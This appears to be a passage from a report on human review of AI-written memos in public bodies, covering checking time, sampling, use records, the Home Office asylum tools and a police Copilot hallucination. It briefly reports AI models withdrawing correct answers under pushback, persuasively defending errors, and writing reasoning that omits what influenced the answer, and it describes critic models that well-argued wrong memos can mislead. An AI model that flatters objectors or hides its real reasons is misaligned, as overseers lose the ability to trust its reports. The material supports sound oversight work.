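The two faults look very different to the officer, but both make the model's reply a poor guide to whether her objection is right. Suppose 20 of every 100 memos contain a wrong recommendation, and the model withdraws 80% of its wrong recommendations and 70% of its correct ones when she objects. If she objects to all 100, it withdraws 16 wrong recommendations and 56 correct ones. Only 22% of the withdrawn recommendations were wrong, barely more than the 20% she started with. If the model never withdrew anything, she would learn nothing from its replies about which recommendations were wrong.

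### Why a proper check takes so long

If the officer can't rely on the chat, she has to compare the memo with the file. Relins and Birks argue that for this kind of work, an institution can't have both a proper check and the promised time saving. Human review made sense for narrow tools because the person and the tool did different jobs. The tool produced a score with a known error rate, and the officer decided whether it made sense given what else she knew, without redoing the calculations. A general-purpose model does the officer's job of reading and weighing the file, so verifying its memo means doing that job again.

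Suppose a case takes an officer 60 minutes without AI. With the model, producing a draft takes 5 minutes and checking it properly takes 45.

time saved = 60 − 5 − 45 = 10 minutes

If a manager demands a saving of 30 minutes per case, the time left for the check is

60 − 5 − 30 = 25 minutes

This is 56% of the 45 minutes a proper check takes. An officer reading a forty-page file from the front at a steady pace would stop on page 22. In the benefits case, she would have missed the hospital letter, which was on page 23.

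An auditor can run the same calculation backwards to estimate how long officers spend on each check. In an eight-hour day, an officer can complete eight cases without AI, or nearly ten with AI and a proper check. If officers are completing 16 a day, they spend an average of 30 minutes on each case and at most 25 on the check, whatever review the office's policy requires.

An office limited to an average of 25 minutes per memo can divide its time unequally. If 40% of the memos recommend refusal, it could give each of those the full 45 minutes and still have about 12 minutes for each recommended approval. More mistaken approvals would get through, which costs public money, but the office would properly check every memo that could lead to someone losing their housing support.

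Relins and Birks go further and recommend that police forces pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have developed evaluation methods specific to policing and used them to show how the models behave in that setting. Whether other institutions should do the same depends partly on how many of their tasks resemble the 60-minute case.

### Where checking is cheap

Some tasks take much longer to do than to check. A court clerk might need a morning to draw up a hearing timetable without clashes, but anyone can check the timetable in a few minutes. Suppose an officer uses a model to find out whether a 400-page file contains a letter from a hospital. She can check a page reference by opening that page, but she would have to read the whole file to be sure that there is no such letter.

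Checking is also quick when the reviewer already knows what the text should contain. An officer who has read the file and made her decision can have a model draft the letter to the claimant, then check the draft about as fast as she can read it. This saves less time than having the model read the file, but nobody has to repeat the analysis to check the output.

A check that is easy to run still misses problems it doesn't test for. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study by Rein, who gave models programming tasks with automatic tests. Programs that passed were often still unfit for use.

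If the benefits memo gives a page number for the eleven-week absence, the officer can confirm the figure in a minute. But the recommendation to refuse also depends on the file containing nothing that excuses the absence, which no page number can show. An office should therefore require a page reference for every statement and have officers use the time this saves to look for what the memo omits.

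Relins and Birks are right about the benefits memo, but their argument is less convincing if it implies that review is worthless unless it repeats all the work. A 25-minute check will catch some errors and may be worth having as long as the office doesn't describe the memo as verified. The office could also give up the time saving and have the officer spend her usual hour on the file, then read the AI memo for anything she missed. The few extra minutes seem worthwhile when someone could lose their home because of the decision.

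### Forming a view before reading the memo

An officer can rely less on the memo by first reading the file and writing down a provisional decision, with the pages that support it. Committing to a decision first may reduce the memo's influence, which is a problem when measuring that influence but helpful in a review.

The best evidence for this approach is indirect and comes from a companion study of the 244 BCG consultants. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, reports that 14% of them did the analysis themselves and used GPT-4 only for specific help. One asked for the formula for a market's growth rate, then did the calculation in Excel. This group made the most accurate recommendations. Another 60% worked with GPT-4 throughout, questioning its output and often letting it lead. The remaining 27% gave GPT-4 almost the whole task, and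 44% of that group, or about one in eight of all the consultants, submitted its output unchanged.

The consultants chose their own way of working, so those who did their own analysis may have been better at it to begin with. Only an experiment that assigned people to each method could separate the effect of the method from that of skill. The result also does not support the idea that intensive questioning makes up for letting the model do the analysis, since the consultants who did most of the questioning were less accurate.

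Reading the whole file first takes up most of the time saved. A quicker option is for the reviewer to read only the documents that came from the claimant or outside bodies before opening the memo. In the benefits case, those would have included the hospital's letter.

### Checking outside the chat

Stackpole reports that the BCG researchers advise people to validate AI output outside the conversation that produced it. The researchers based this advice on the tactics they catalogued, not on a trial comparing validation inside and outside the conversation. It still seems sound, because a document such as a hospital letter does not change in response to an officer's questions.

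In *AI doesn't just make mistakes. It defends them*, Ferrazzi and Smith would also accept validation in a different session or with a second model. A new session removes the earlier answer, which the model might otherwise repeat. But if the officer asks the same model about the same file, the second draft may well omit the same letter.

The BCG researchers also recommend training staff to recognise persuasive tactics. Ferrazzi and Smith list warning signs, such as replies that become longer and more confident after an objection. A good answer to a difficult question may also be long and confident, so these signs give an officer a reason to check the file but don't show that the memo is wrong. Limiting the length of replies might help more. Limits on length and speed erased the AI's lead over coached debaters, though those debates didn't involve reviewing memos.

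One remedy with direct experimental support is to add a little friction to the review of AI-written text. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes an experiment in which this made the results more accurate without significantly increasing the time people took. This suggests that reviewers can catch some errors with little extra time, but friction cannot replace reading the file. An on-screen prompt to recheck a date may lead an officer to correct it, but she would have to return to the file to find a letter that the text left out.

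### Reasons for agreeing, and a second reviewer

Many offices ask an officer to explain her decision only when she disagrees with a recommendation. Agreeing then takes one click, while disagreeing takes a paragraph and perhaps a conversation with her manager. Requiring written reasons for both would remove that difference, though the argument for doing so is based on incentives rather than a trial. The rule is also easy to evade, because an officer can paste "I have reviewed the file and agree" into every case or ask a chatbot to write the reasons. It would be harder to evade a requirement to cite one page of the file that the recommendation doesn't mention and explain why it doesn't change the decision.

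The most reliable remedy is probably to have a second reviewer decide the case from the file, without seeing the memo or the first officer's notes. This takes the full 60 minutes, so an office could not do it for every case, but it could for a random sample. If an office handles 1,000 cases a year and properly checks each one, the AI saves about 167 hours, and redoing 50 cases from scratch would take 50 of those hours.

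Suppose the second reviewers reach a different outcome in 6 of the 50 cases, or 12%. The rate for all the cases could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 24%. Some of this disagreement would occur without AI, because two officers working unaided also disagree sometimes. The office therefore also needs to know how often unaided officers disagree, preferably from cases it decided before it bought the tool. The sample does little for claimants outside it unless the office checks other files for the errors it finds.

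### A second model as critic

The BCG researchers also suggest "judge agents", which are models that criticise other models' output and raise counterarguments. A judge agent is cheap enough to run on every memo and doesn't get tired. But a memo persuasive enough to mislead an officer might also mislead the judge agent.

In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested how easily people could change a model's answer. They used 308 five-option multiple-choice questions about patients and told the model that a clinician had chosen a particular answer. They kept the case the same and varied the description of the clinician. The table gives the share of cases in which the model switched to the clinician's answer after initially choosing a different one.

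| Description of the clinician | GPT-4o | Qwen3.7-plus | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical student | 2.0% | 3.1% | 3.5% |
| Specialist in the field | 12.8% | 5.8% | 14.4% |
| Right in none of nine earlier cases | 0.8% | 0.7% | 2.4% |
| Right in all nine earlier cases | 18.8% | 9.0% | 16.6% |

The models never saw the nine earlier cases, so an unsupported claim about them was enough to change answers. Even so, the models usually kept their own answer when the clinician gave no argument. Adding a plausible but fabricated argument for a wrong answer had a larger effect, changing about 30% of initially correct decisions to that answer.

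Sound arguments persuaded the models more often than fabricated ones, so the models had some ability to tell good arguments from bad. GPT-4o corrected 58% of its wrong answers when a medical student gave the right answer with good reasons, but only 36% when a specialist gave it without reasons. The models' stated confidence was much less useful. When the clinician gave no argument, confidence averaged about 90 out of 100 for wrong decisions and only one or two points more for correct ones. An office that sent a human only the critic's low-confidence verdicts would miss most of its mistakes.

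Zhu and colleagues studied people trying to persuade a model on exam questions with one right answer, not a critic reading another model's memo. But such a critic also receives a conclusion with a fluent argument, the condition that did the most damage in the study. A critic that approved three in ten well-argued wrong memos could make review worse by giving the officer another reason to sign.

An office can reduce this risk by withholding the memo from the critic at first. It would give the critic the file and the residence rule, and ask for every page that could count for or against the claimant. The officer would then compare that list with the memo. The critic also shouldn't see the author's job title, department or past success rate. Most importantly, the critic should be able to add pages to the officer's reading but never to approve a memo, because checking a wrongly flagged page takes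 the officer only a minute or two, while she may never open page 23 if the critic wrongly clears the memo.

If the officer misses 50% of omissions and the critic model misses 40%, together they would miss 20%, provided their errors are unrelated. But if the critic tends to overlook the same pages as the model that wrote the memo, together they could miss close to 40% of the omissions that actually occur. Buying the critic from a different developer may help, but only a test on closed cases can show how much.

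### Signs that review has become nominal

Human review is nominal when a person approves AI output without any real chance of finding its errors. Each of the signs of nominal review below also has innocent explanations.

| Sign | What to compare it with | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Officers almost never override the memo | The error rate found by second reviewers working from the file alone | The tool is accurate, or the cases are easy |
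| Officers approve memos faster than anyone could read the file | Number of pages multiplied by a realistic reading time | They read the file earlier, or on paper |
| Officers open the memo but no other document | The pages they cite in their reasons | The office also keeps a paper file |
| Written reasons repeat the memo's phrases | The same officers' reasons from before the tool arrived | The law requires standard wording |
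| One or two officers make nearly all the overrides | How the office assigns cases | They get the hardest files |
| Output per officer has doubled | The time a proper check takes | The office has simplified its rules |

An override rate near zero is the easiest sign to find and to misread. Suppose 5% of an office's memos are wrong and officers catch 60% of those. They would then override 3% of all memos, or about 12 in every 400. The chance of seeing no overrides at all in 400 cases would be

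0.97⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000005

or about one in 200,000. If an office reports none, either its memos are much better than that or its officers are catching almost nothing. The override rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations, but a few dozen second reviews from the file, or a test with planted errors, usually can.

A high override rate doesn't always mean that officers are reviewing the AI's memos effectively. They may override the memos mainly for applicants they already favour, or the software may count their spelling corrections as overrides. An auditor should read some of the overrides and check whether any changed an outcome.

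Reading times stop being informative if managers turn them into targets. An officer who knows that the software flags approvals under 20 minutes can leave the file open without reading it. A better check is to ask her to go through a recent case and explain which pages mattered and what would have changed her mind. If she can't, the auditor should find out how many cases she had on the day she reviewed it before criticising her.

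An office that finds its reviews are nominal can reduce caseloads, limit the tool to tasks that are quick to check, or accept that nobody is checking some of the memos. Another reminder to read carefully won't give officers the 20 extra minutes they need for each case. If the office accepts unchecked memos, it should stop describing the officer's signature as a review, so that an appeal tribunal doesn't assume somebody compared the memo with the file.

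## Recording, disclosing and auditing AI use

An appeal tribunal can tell whether anyone compared a memo with the file only if someone kept evidence of the comparison. Institutions can make their AI use visible in five ways, each for a different audience.

| Mechanism | What it shows | Who sees it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use record | What an official asked, what the model answered and what became of the answer | Managers, auditors, a court that asks for it | How far the answer changed the official's mind |
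| Public register | Which tools an institution runs, and for what | Anyone | Individual decisions, and tools that nobody entered |
| Notice | That AI text played a part in this person's case | The person affected | The text itself, unless a copy comes with the notice |
| Information request | Whatever chats and documents the institution kept | The requester, often a journalist or campaigner | Deleted chats, and anything an exemption covers |
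| Independent audit | How often a tool and its users go wrong | The body that ordered the audit, and the public if it publishes | Most individual cases |

A public register would have done little for the restaurant owner, because an entry for a general-purpose chatbot wouldn't mention her file. She needed a notice that the memo existed, and the court needed the record behind it. Audits and requests for chat logs also depend on such records, since an office can't provide outputs or logs it didn't keep.

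### The fields of a use record

A use record is a saved account of which AI tool someone used, what they asked it, what it answered and what they did with the answer. These details would have been enough for the restaurant memo.

| Field | What to keep | What a court could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Case and user | File number, the official's name, date and time | Which decisions this tool touched |
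| Tool | Product, exact model version, settings | Whether the supplier had just changed the model |
| Instructions | The official's prompt, and any standing instruction that the software adds | Whether somebody asked for grounds to refuse |
| Input | The documents that the model actually received | Whether page 41 reached the model |
| Output | Every answer in full, including discarded drafts | Whether an earlier draft mentioned the new owner |
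| Onward use | Edits, and each document the text went into | How the phrase about escalation got into the council's letter |
| Check | Pages the official opened, her view before reading the memo, errors she found | Whether anyone compared the memo with the file |

The input field is easy to overlook, but without it a reviewer cannot tell from the memo why the change of ownership is missing. Some software cuts a long file to fit a length limit without telling the user. If the model received only the first 40 pages, the software caused the omission. If it received all 60, the model left out the change of ownership, and a different instruction might have kept it in.

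Software can capture the first five fields automatically, which is much safer than asking busy staff to fill in a form. The officer has to help complete the last two, so the office should keep that part short, perhaps a page reference for each reason and a sentence on what she thought before she opened the memo. The office should keep the record for as long as anyone can still challenge the decision. Because the record contains copies of sensitive files, the office also has to restrict who can open it.

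Even a complete record doesn't measure influence. It can show that the officer had page 41 open for two seconds and that the letter repeats the memo's wording, but auditors can only infer what the panel would have decided without the memo.

### Asking the model why

If nobody kept a record, asking the model why it left something out can produce a badly misleading answer. In a 2023 experiment, Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions, with worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then favoured A on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their written reasoning gave other grounds for choosing A and hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

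Later models write out long reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Current models may do better.

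The evidence is more encouraging for difficult problems. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that when a model can't solve a task without writing out intermediate steps, those steps are a much better guide to what produced the answer. But a model can leave out a hospital letter without writing any steps, so a log of its reasoning would probably contain nothing about page 23 of the benefits file.

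Relins and Birks point out that analysts of narrow tools can use a better method, systematically varying the inputs to see which ones change the score. An auditor can try something similar with a memo. In the benefits case, she could run the file 20 times with the consultancy's instruction to put grounds for refusal first, and 20 times with a neutral instruction. If the hospital letter appears in 4 memos under the first instruction and 17 under the second, the consultancy's instruction is very likely part of the reason the letter gets left out, whatever explanation the model produces. This works only if the office kept the instruction and can still run the same version of the model.

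### Public registers

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template that public bodies fill in to describe an algorithmic tool, and central government departments have had to use it since 2024. It covers tools that the public uses directly and tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, so a department can't leave a tool out just because a person makes the final decision.

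The Dutch government opened a national algorithm register in December 2022, after the childcare benefits scandal. Both ministries and municipalities publish entries, which is useful because local offices make many of the decisions that people notice. US federal agencies publish yearly inventories that list AI by use. This suits general-purpose models better than a list of products would, since one chatbot can have dozens of uses.

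All three depend on institutions to declare their own tools and describe them fairly. An inventory will repeat any classification mistake, such as the Department of Veterans Affairs treating its chat tools as something like a search engine. A missing entry is even harder to notice, because readers see only what departments chose to enter. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a British legal charity, says her team found 11 high-risk AI systems in use across government that were missing from the UK register, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

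### Requests for chat logs

Outsiders can use freedom-of-information laws to request officials' chats with AI. In March 2025, *New Scientist* obtained a few of Peter Kyle's questions to ChatGPT from his department, including one about why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI. The release matters more than ChatGPT's answers because the department accepted that a minister's official chats are records the public can request.

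The journalist Nate Sanford, reporting for the public broadcasters Cascade PBS and KNKX, had much more success in Washington State that year. He obtained thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs from the cities of Everett and Bellingham, where staff had used it for work such as drafting letters and policy documents. With logs on that scale, an outsider can see habits as well as single mistakes, and compare a prompt with the letter the city eventually sent.

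Such requests still come after the decision, and they suit journalists who can wait months better than claimants who face an appeal deadline. They also fail when an institution says it has no prompts, as the German digital ministry did.

### The Home Office's asylum tools

The UK's interior ministry, the Home Office, uses two AI tools in asylum casework, and this is the most complete example of these mechanisms failing together. Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) condenses the transcript of a claimant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. Asylum Policy Search (APS) finds and summarises official notes on conditions in the claimant's country. Both run on an OpenAI model. WIRED's report, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, names GPT-4, while Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* names GPT-4o. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026)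 reports that no published government document names the model.

The Home Office did publish results from its pilots, which ran between May and December 2024, in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). Caseworkers given an AI summary took 23 minutes (32%) less to review transcripts than a comparison group. The AI policy search tool saved another 37 minutes per case. Specialists read every summary before a caseworker saw it and withdrew 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The quality of decisions appeared about the same with and without the tools.

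The pilot couldn't show how a bad summary affects a decision, because caseworkers never saw the withdrawn summaries. No interviewee felt that a summary had influenced them, but this is weak evidence because only 11 caseworkers gave interviews about ACS, and people are often poor judges of what changed their minds. The 23% of surveyed users who weren't fully confident in the summaries were only about six people, since the figure comes from 26 responses. The Home Office acknowledged that the pilots were small and recommended continuous monitoring and a full evaluation after deployment.

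APS reached all asylum decision-makers in July 2025. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister then responsible, Norris (2026), said that ACS became operational on 27 April 2026.

Open Rights Group, a British digital rights nonprofit, then spent six months trying to find out how the Home Office was checking the tools. Two MPs helped by asking parliamentary questions. In October 2026 the group reported that the ministry doesn't tell claimants about the tools, hasn't entered either one in the public register and plans no independent audit. It found no quality control for the text that APS generates. For ACS, the ministry's own experts had checked 0.3% of the summaries from April to July.

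The 0.3% is an estimate because the ministry hasn't disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. The experts checked 203. Illingworth says the Home Office handles an average of 17,515 cases a month, which gives roughly 70,000 over four months. That total may well be too high. ACS started only in the last days of April, and the ministry had cut the whole queue of undecided cases to below 50,000 the previous November, according to the borders inspector's report, *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026). If the tool produced 35,000 summaries, the experts checked 0.6% of them.

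Of the 203 summaries, 45 (22%) failed. Reviewers then rechecked 56 summaries and failed 30 of them, or 15% of the original sample, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. With a sample this size, a confirmed rate of 15% means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 20%. ACS therefore seems to be doing worse than in the pilot, though the failure rate may not have risen by as much as from 9% to 22%. The pilot may also have used a different standard for failure.

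The current standard is the more serious problem. Illingworth quotes the ministry's explanation that a summary fails if experts find it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or score it 2 or below for consistency. They also score its relevance, including whether it left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score can't make it fail. The restaurant memo would probably have passed, because it contained no false statements and gave the panel a very clear orientation.

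Caseworkers can report bad summaries to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months. The low number is weak evidence that the summaries are good because, at least in the pilot, they included no transcript references, so a caseworker who suspected an error had to search the transcript for it.

The Open Rights Group also asked for the prompts, and the ministry refused. Illingworth counted ten information requests, five of which failed on grounds of cost. In immigration more widely, officials routinely cite national security to refuse or redact answers, according to the Open Rights Group's *New report*. The data regulator is investigating the ministry's refusal to explain how staff use the two tools and how it trained them.

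A summary may also become impossible to reconstruct. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI told WIRED it will retire GPT-4 in January. If the tools do run on GPT-4 and the ministry hasn't kept each summary with its prompt, a tribunal hearing an appeal next summer may be unable to find out what the caseworker read.

### The Home Office's reply, and what inspectors have seen

The Home Office replies that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that the tools only help them navigate interview records and policy information. Norris told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that regular quality checks assess whether they considered every document. The Home Office has also promised to publish updated evaluations.

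Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes saved came from the time caseworkers spent on transcripts, so they save time only to the extent that they read the summary instead of the transcript. This is slightly overstated, because a person who already knows the outline of an account can read the full version faster. A log of which transcript pages caseworkers open would show whether Illingworth is right.

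The ministry says the tool is not yet on the register because development began before the standard became mandatory, and that the records "are being completed retrospectively". But Illingworth points out that the register already lists summarising tools from the courts, prosecutors and school inspectors. The nature of the tool therefore doesn't seem to prevent it from being listed.

No independent body had inspected ACS in live use when the Open Rights Group reported. Tuckett's inspection of asylum casework was published in June 2026, but its fieldwork ended before the rollout and it has only one paragraph on AI. Inspectors found that APS varied in effectiveness and reliability. They also found evidence that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters, and managers said they had dealt with this. Of 252 decision-makers surveyed, 38 said they had used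 AI tools other than the two official ones. Even a thorough entry for ACS and APS in the public register would not have revealed the use of these other tools.

In October 2026 WIRED reported that the inspectorate had asked the Open Rights Group for more information while choosing its topics for the coming year. The inspectorate wouldn't confirm that it was considering the tools.

Its earlier work on asylum shows that an outside auditor can report findings an institution is unlikely to publish about itself. The Home Office calculated that 62% of sampled asylum decisions met its quality standard in the year to October 2025, while the inspectors calculated 54% for the same period, and nobody could reconcile the two figures. Tuckett also warned about a plan to relabel some unsatisfactory decisions as "correct decisions with errors".

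The report also shows the limits of inspection. The inspectorate can recommend changes but can't order them, and a 2021 recommendation to publish a service standard was still open nearly five years later. Inspectors therefore need another body, such as a parliamentary committee, to ask the minister why nothing has changed.

APS needs a different sort of auditor, because checking its answers requires knowledge of the countries concerned. Alsherif and Deen (2026) suggest that the Independent Advisory Group on Country Information, which already reviews the Home Office's country notes, should also consider AI summaries of those notes.

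### How many summaries to check

Checking 0.3% of summaries sounds negligent, but the number checked matters much more than the percentage. Suppose an office produces 20,000 summaries and checks 0.3% of them, which is 60. If 9% of all its summaries are faulty, the usual 95% margin on its estimate is

1.96 × √(0.09 × 0.91 ÷ 60) ≈ 0.072

or about 7 points either way. The office might easily find a fault rate of 2% or of 16%, so it couldn't tell a rather good tool from a bad one.

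Rare faults are a bigger worry. Suppose 1% of the summaries contain a grave fault, such as leaving out that the claimant was tortured. That would affect 200 people. The chance that a random sample of 60 contains none of these summaries is

0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55

or about 55%. An office that checked 60 summaries and found nothing grave would therefore have learned very little. If its reviewers also overlooked half of the grave faults in front of them, the chance of finding none would rise to about 74%.

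The Home Office checked 203 summaries. A sample of that size has a 13% chance of containing no example of a fault that affects 1% of summaries, and reducing that chance to 5% takes a sample of about 300. The required sample is nearly the same whether an office produces 20,000 summaries or 200,000, so under a rule that sets a fixed percentage, small offices would check too few summaries and large ones more than necessary.

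An office might object that proper checks take too long, since a reviewer has to read the whole transcript to notice what a summary left out. The Home Office's pilot figures imply that reviewing a transcript without AI takes about 72 minutes, because 23 minutes is 32% of 72. Checking 300 summaries at that pace would take

300 × 72 ÷ 60 = 360 hours

If the tool saves 23 minutes on each of the 20,000 summaries, it saves about 7,670 hours. Auditing an adequate sample would take less than 5% of that time.

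The Home Office may not need a separate exercise to check summaries. Its assessors routinely sampled about 3,000 asylum decisions in the year to October 2025, according to Tuckett's figures. If they also compared the summary with the transcript while reviewing each case, the ministry could check thousands of summaries.

The auditor should choose the sample at random and not let the office pick it. But a random sample will contain few cases of any unusual kind. If 2% of claimants speak a language that the interpreters handle badly, a sample of 60 will include about one of them. The auditor should draw extra cases from such groups, and from refusals, where a missing fact is most likely to have hurt the claimant. She must then weight the results so that the extra cases don't distort the overall rate.

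### Telling the person affected

Norris told Parliament that asylum claimants receive no details of the ministry's processes or tools, and that AI has not changed this. Withholding these details has some logic, since no office tells applicants which search software it uses. But as the Electronic Immigration Network reports, Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), written by lawyers at Cloisters chambers, stresses that both tools write new text for the decision-maker rather than only indexing existing text. It argues that refusing claimants the chance to correct an inaccurate summary may breach data protection law. A campaign group commissioned the opinion, and a court may disagree with it.

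The practical case for notice seems stronger than the legal one. Claimants may correct the record of their interview, but Illingworth notes that they can't see the summary. They are the people most likely to notice an omission. If the office had sent the woman in the benefits case the one-page memo before deciding and asked what was missing, she could have told it about her nine weeks in hospital.

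A bare statement that the office uses AI would have helped her much less, and it might not help the decision-maker much either. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written policy messages that were labelled as written by an AI, labelled as written by a human expert, or left unlabelled. Most people believed the labels, but the messages were about equally persuasive in all three conditions. Licensing councillors might react differently, but the result gives no reason to expect that a label on the memo would have protected the restaurant owner.

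People who deal with several public bodies could receive a notice about AI with every letter and soon stop reading the notices. An asylum claimant may not read English, may have no lawyer and may find it painful to go through their account again. An office should therefore treat a correction as useful evidence but never treat silence as agreement that a summary is accurate.

An office that has disclosed its use of AI may even become less careful. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who earned more when the estimates were too high. When the advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to offset it. The advisers were humans with a financial motive, so the comparison with an AI memo is loose, but the result is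 still a reason to require the same checks whether or not the claimant knows about the memo.

Staff have their own reasons not to disclose AI use. Across 13 experiments, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann (2025) found that people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI for work. Trust fell less when people disclosed this themselves than when someone else exposed them, but an official who expects nobody to find out keeps the most trust by saying nothing. Requests for chat logs could increase concealment by pushing staff towards personal accounts that leave the institution no record.

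An institution can weaken that incentive by automatically logging the use of its official tools, so that staff don't have to admit to using them, and by providing an approved tool that is good enough for the work. It should also reserve discipline for concealed or prohibited use. If an officer gets into trouble for reporting that she pasted a file into the wrong chatbot, her colleagues will stop reporting such mistakes.

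## Investigating and correcting a decision after AI has misled it

In October 2025 an advisory group in Birmingham, England, barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match against Aston Villa. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban. When the force later set out its reasons in writing, it cited a Maccabi match against West Ham United that never took place. Microsoft's chatbot Copilot had invented the match, but the chief constable told Parliament that his force didn't use AI. Several public bodies have since investigated, so the error can be traced almost day by day.

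### From a Copilot search to the ban

The safety advisory group brings together the city council, the police and others to advise on the ground's safety certificate, which the council issues. Within the police, a gold commander sets the strategy for an operation and a silver commander plans how to carry it out.

The dates below come from three documents: the chief constable's letter to MPs (Guildford, 2026); the chief inspector of constabulary's interim findings in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026); and *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (Home Affairs Committee, 2026), by the parliamentary committee that questioned Guildford.

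| Date in 2025 | Event | Copilot material |
|---|---|---|
| 5 September | The force's intelligence manager uses Copilot to find out when Maccabi last played in the UK | The false match goes by email to the silver commander, who notes it in his plan |
| 17 September | First meeting of the gold commander's group | The intelligence manager includes the false match in a briefing |
| 1 October | Dutch commanders describe, by video, the disorder around Maccabi's match in Amsterdam in November 2024 | None known |
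| 7 October | Police brief the advisory group orally | None known |
| 10 October | The gold commander writes to the group's chair, who had asked for a clearer rationale | Claims about Amsterdam, some of them from an AI search |
| 16 October | After another oral briefing, the group bars away fans | None known in the briefing |
| 24 October | The group reconsiders, with a written police report | The false match, and partly AI-generated claims about Amsterdam |

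Nobody checked the match in the seven weeks between the search and the report. According to Hansard's *Home Affairs Committee* (2026), the committee's chair, Karen Bradley, told the Commons that one phone call to London's Metropolitan Police would have exposed the error. Cooke found that some of the report's material had bypassed the force's intelligence unit, and that the commander responsible for intelligence did not help prepare it.

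Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the report and traces only the false match to Copilot. Some of the others look like ordinary human error. The report said 5,000 officers had policed the Amsterdam match, but the Dutch commanders told inspectors they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. The report also said Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river, but according to the Dutch police, one Maccabi supporter went into a canal, apparently thrown by a pro-Palestinian group.

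The committee later saw confidential evidence that some key claims about Amsterdam had also come from Copilot, but it doesn't say exactly which ones. The notes of the call with the Dutch police might have helped separate what an officer misheard from what Copilot invented, but the officer who took them typed them into an email eight days later and threw them away.

It is also unclear whether anyone broke a rule by using Copilot. Bradley told the Commons that the force had not yet authorised it. But according to minutes quoted by The Jewish Chronicle, an assistant chief constable told an independent ethics panel on 17 September that the force had written a policy on Copilot and would reserve the tool for office-based support staff. An intelligence manager could easily have thought that this group included them.

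### What Parliament heard

On 1 December 2025 Guildford told the committee that the false match came from "social media scraping", not an AI search. On 6 January 2026 he said that the force did not use AI and that a Google search had produced the match. He writes that he learned about Copilot on 9 January. He corrected his evidence three days later and apologised.

The committee accepted that Guildford had not meant to mislead it, because nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence. But it understood that people inside the force had already disclosed the AI use by 6 January, and it criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". MPs had asked him about AI five weeks earlier. A follow-up letter from Jones (2025) shows that the policing minister had asked where the intelligence came from before that.

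The inspectors had more success than the MPs. One interviewee told them that the match was "an AI hallucination", and Guildford says he found out while the force was responding to the inspection. The MPs had questioned senior officers who relied on what others told them, whereas the inspectors carried out 20 interviews, including some with more junior staff, and collected about 200 documents. In a case like this, the first person to question is whoever typed the prompt, and the first document to request is the saved chat.

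### How far Copilot moved the decision

The published findings differ on how much the AI output mattered. Cooke emphasises confirmation bias, saying the force favoured information that fitted its view of Maccabi's fans. He says the false match appeared in the report of 24 October, eight days after the ban, but the Independent Office for Police Conduct, the watchdog that investigates officers, says the same report "underpinned the decision to ban Maccabi fans" (IOPC, 2026).

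The report can't have caused the ban, which the group had decided on eight days earlier, but it could have helped to keep the ban in place. The group's chair described the meeting of 24 October as "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue", and the ban still stood when the teams played on 6 November. The watchdog's wording makes sense for the decision to keep the ban but not for the decision to impose it.

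The false match probably had little effect on the police recommendation. The commanders knew about it by 17 September and were still planning for away fans to attend. They changed their minds after the call with the Dutch police on 1 October and after reading official Dutch reports.

The claims about Amsterdam are more serious, because the committee identifies the force's view of events there as the "tipping point". The published documents don't show when somebody asked Copilot about Amsterdam. If it was before 7 October, the answer may have helped to form the recommendation. If it was on 9 or 10 October, in response to the chair's request for a clearer rationale, the answer provided reasons for a view the officers already held. On 8 October, the gold commander had asked the group to review away fans' attendance. Even on the later date, the claims reached the chair six days before the ban.

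On this evidence, the group would most likely have imposed the ban even without Copilot. The force was worried about a repeat of the violence by Legia Warsaw fans in 2023, and it had intelligence that some people in Birmingham planned to "arm themselves" against the visitors. But the force would have had a weaker case to present on 24 October, and it is less certain that the ban would have survived an accurate report.

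Confirmation bias and AI error can both help explain the same decision. An officer who already expects trouble from a group of fans has little reason to check a chatbot's answer that confirms this expectation. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found the same tendency in some of their experiments on advice about teachers. An investigation that looked only for AI errors would have corrected the false match but left the force's one-sided account of Amsterdam largely intact.

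### What each forum could do

| Forum | What it could do | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Police and crime commissioner, who oversees the force | Question the chief constable in public, refer him to the watchdog | The committee found that he seemed to put defending the chief constable first |
| Home Affairs Committee | Question witnesses in public, obtain recordings, publish findings | It could not discipline anyone, and twice received false answers |
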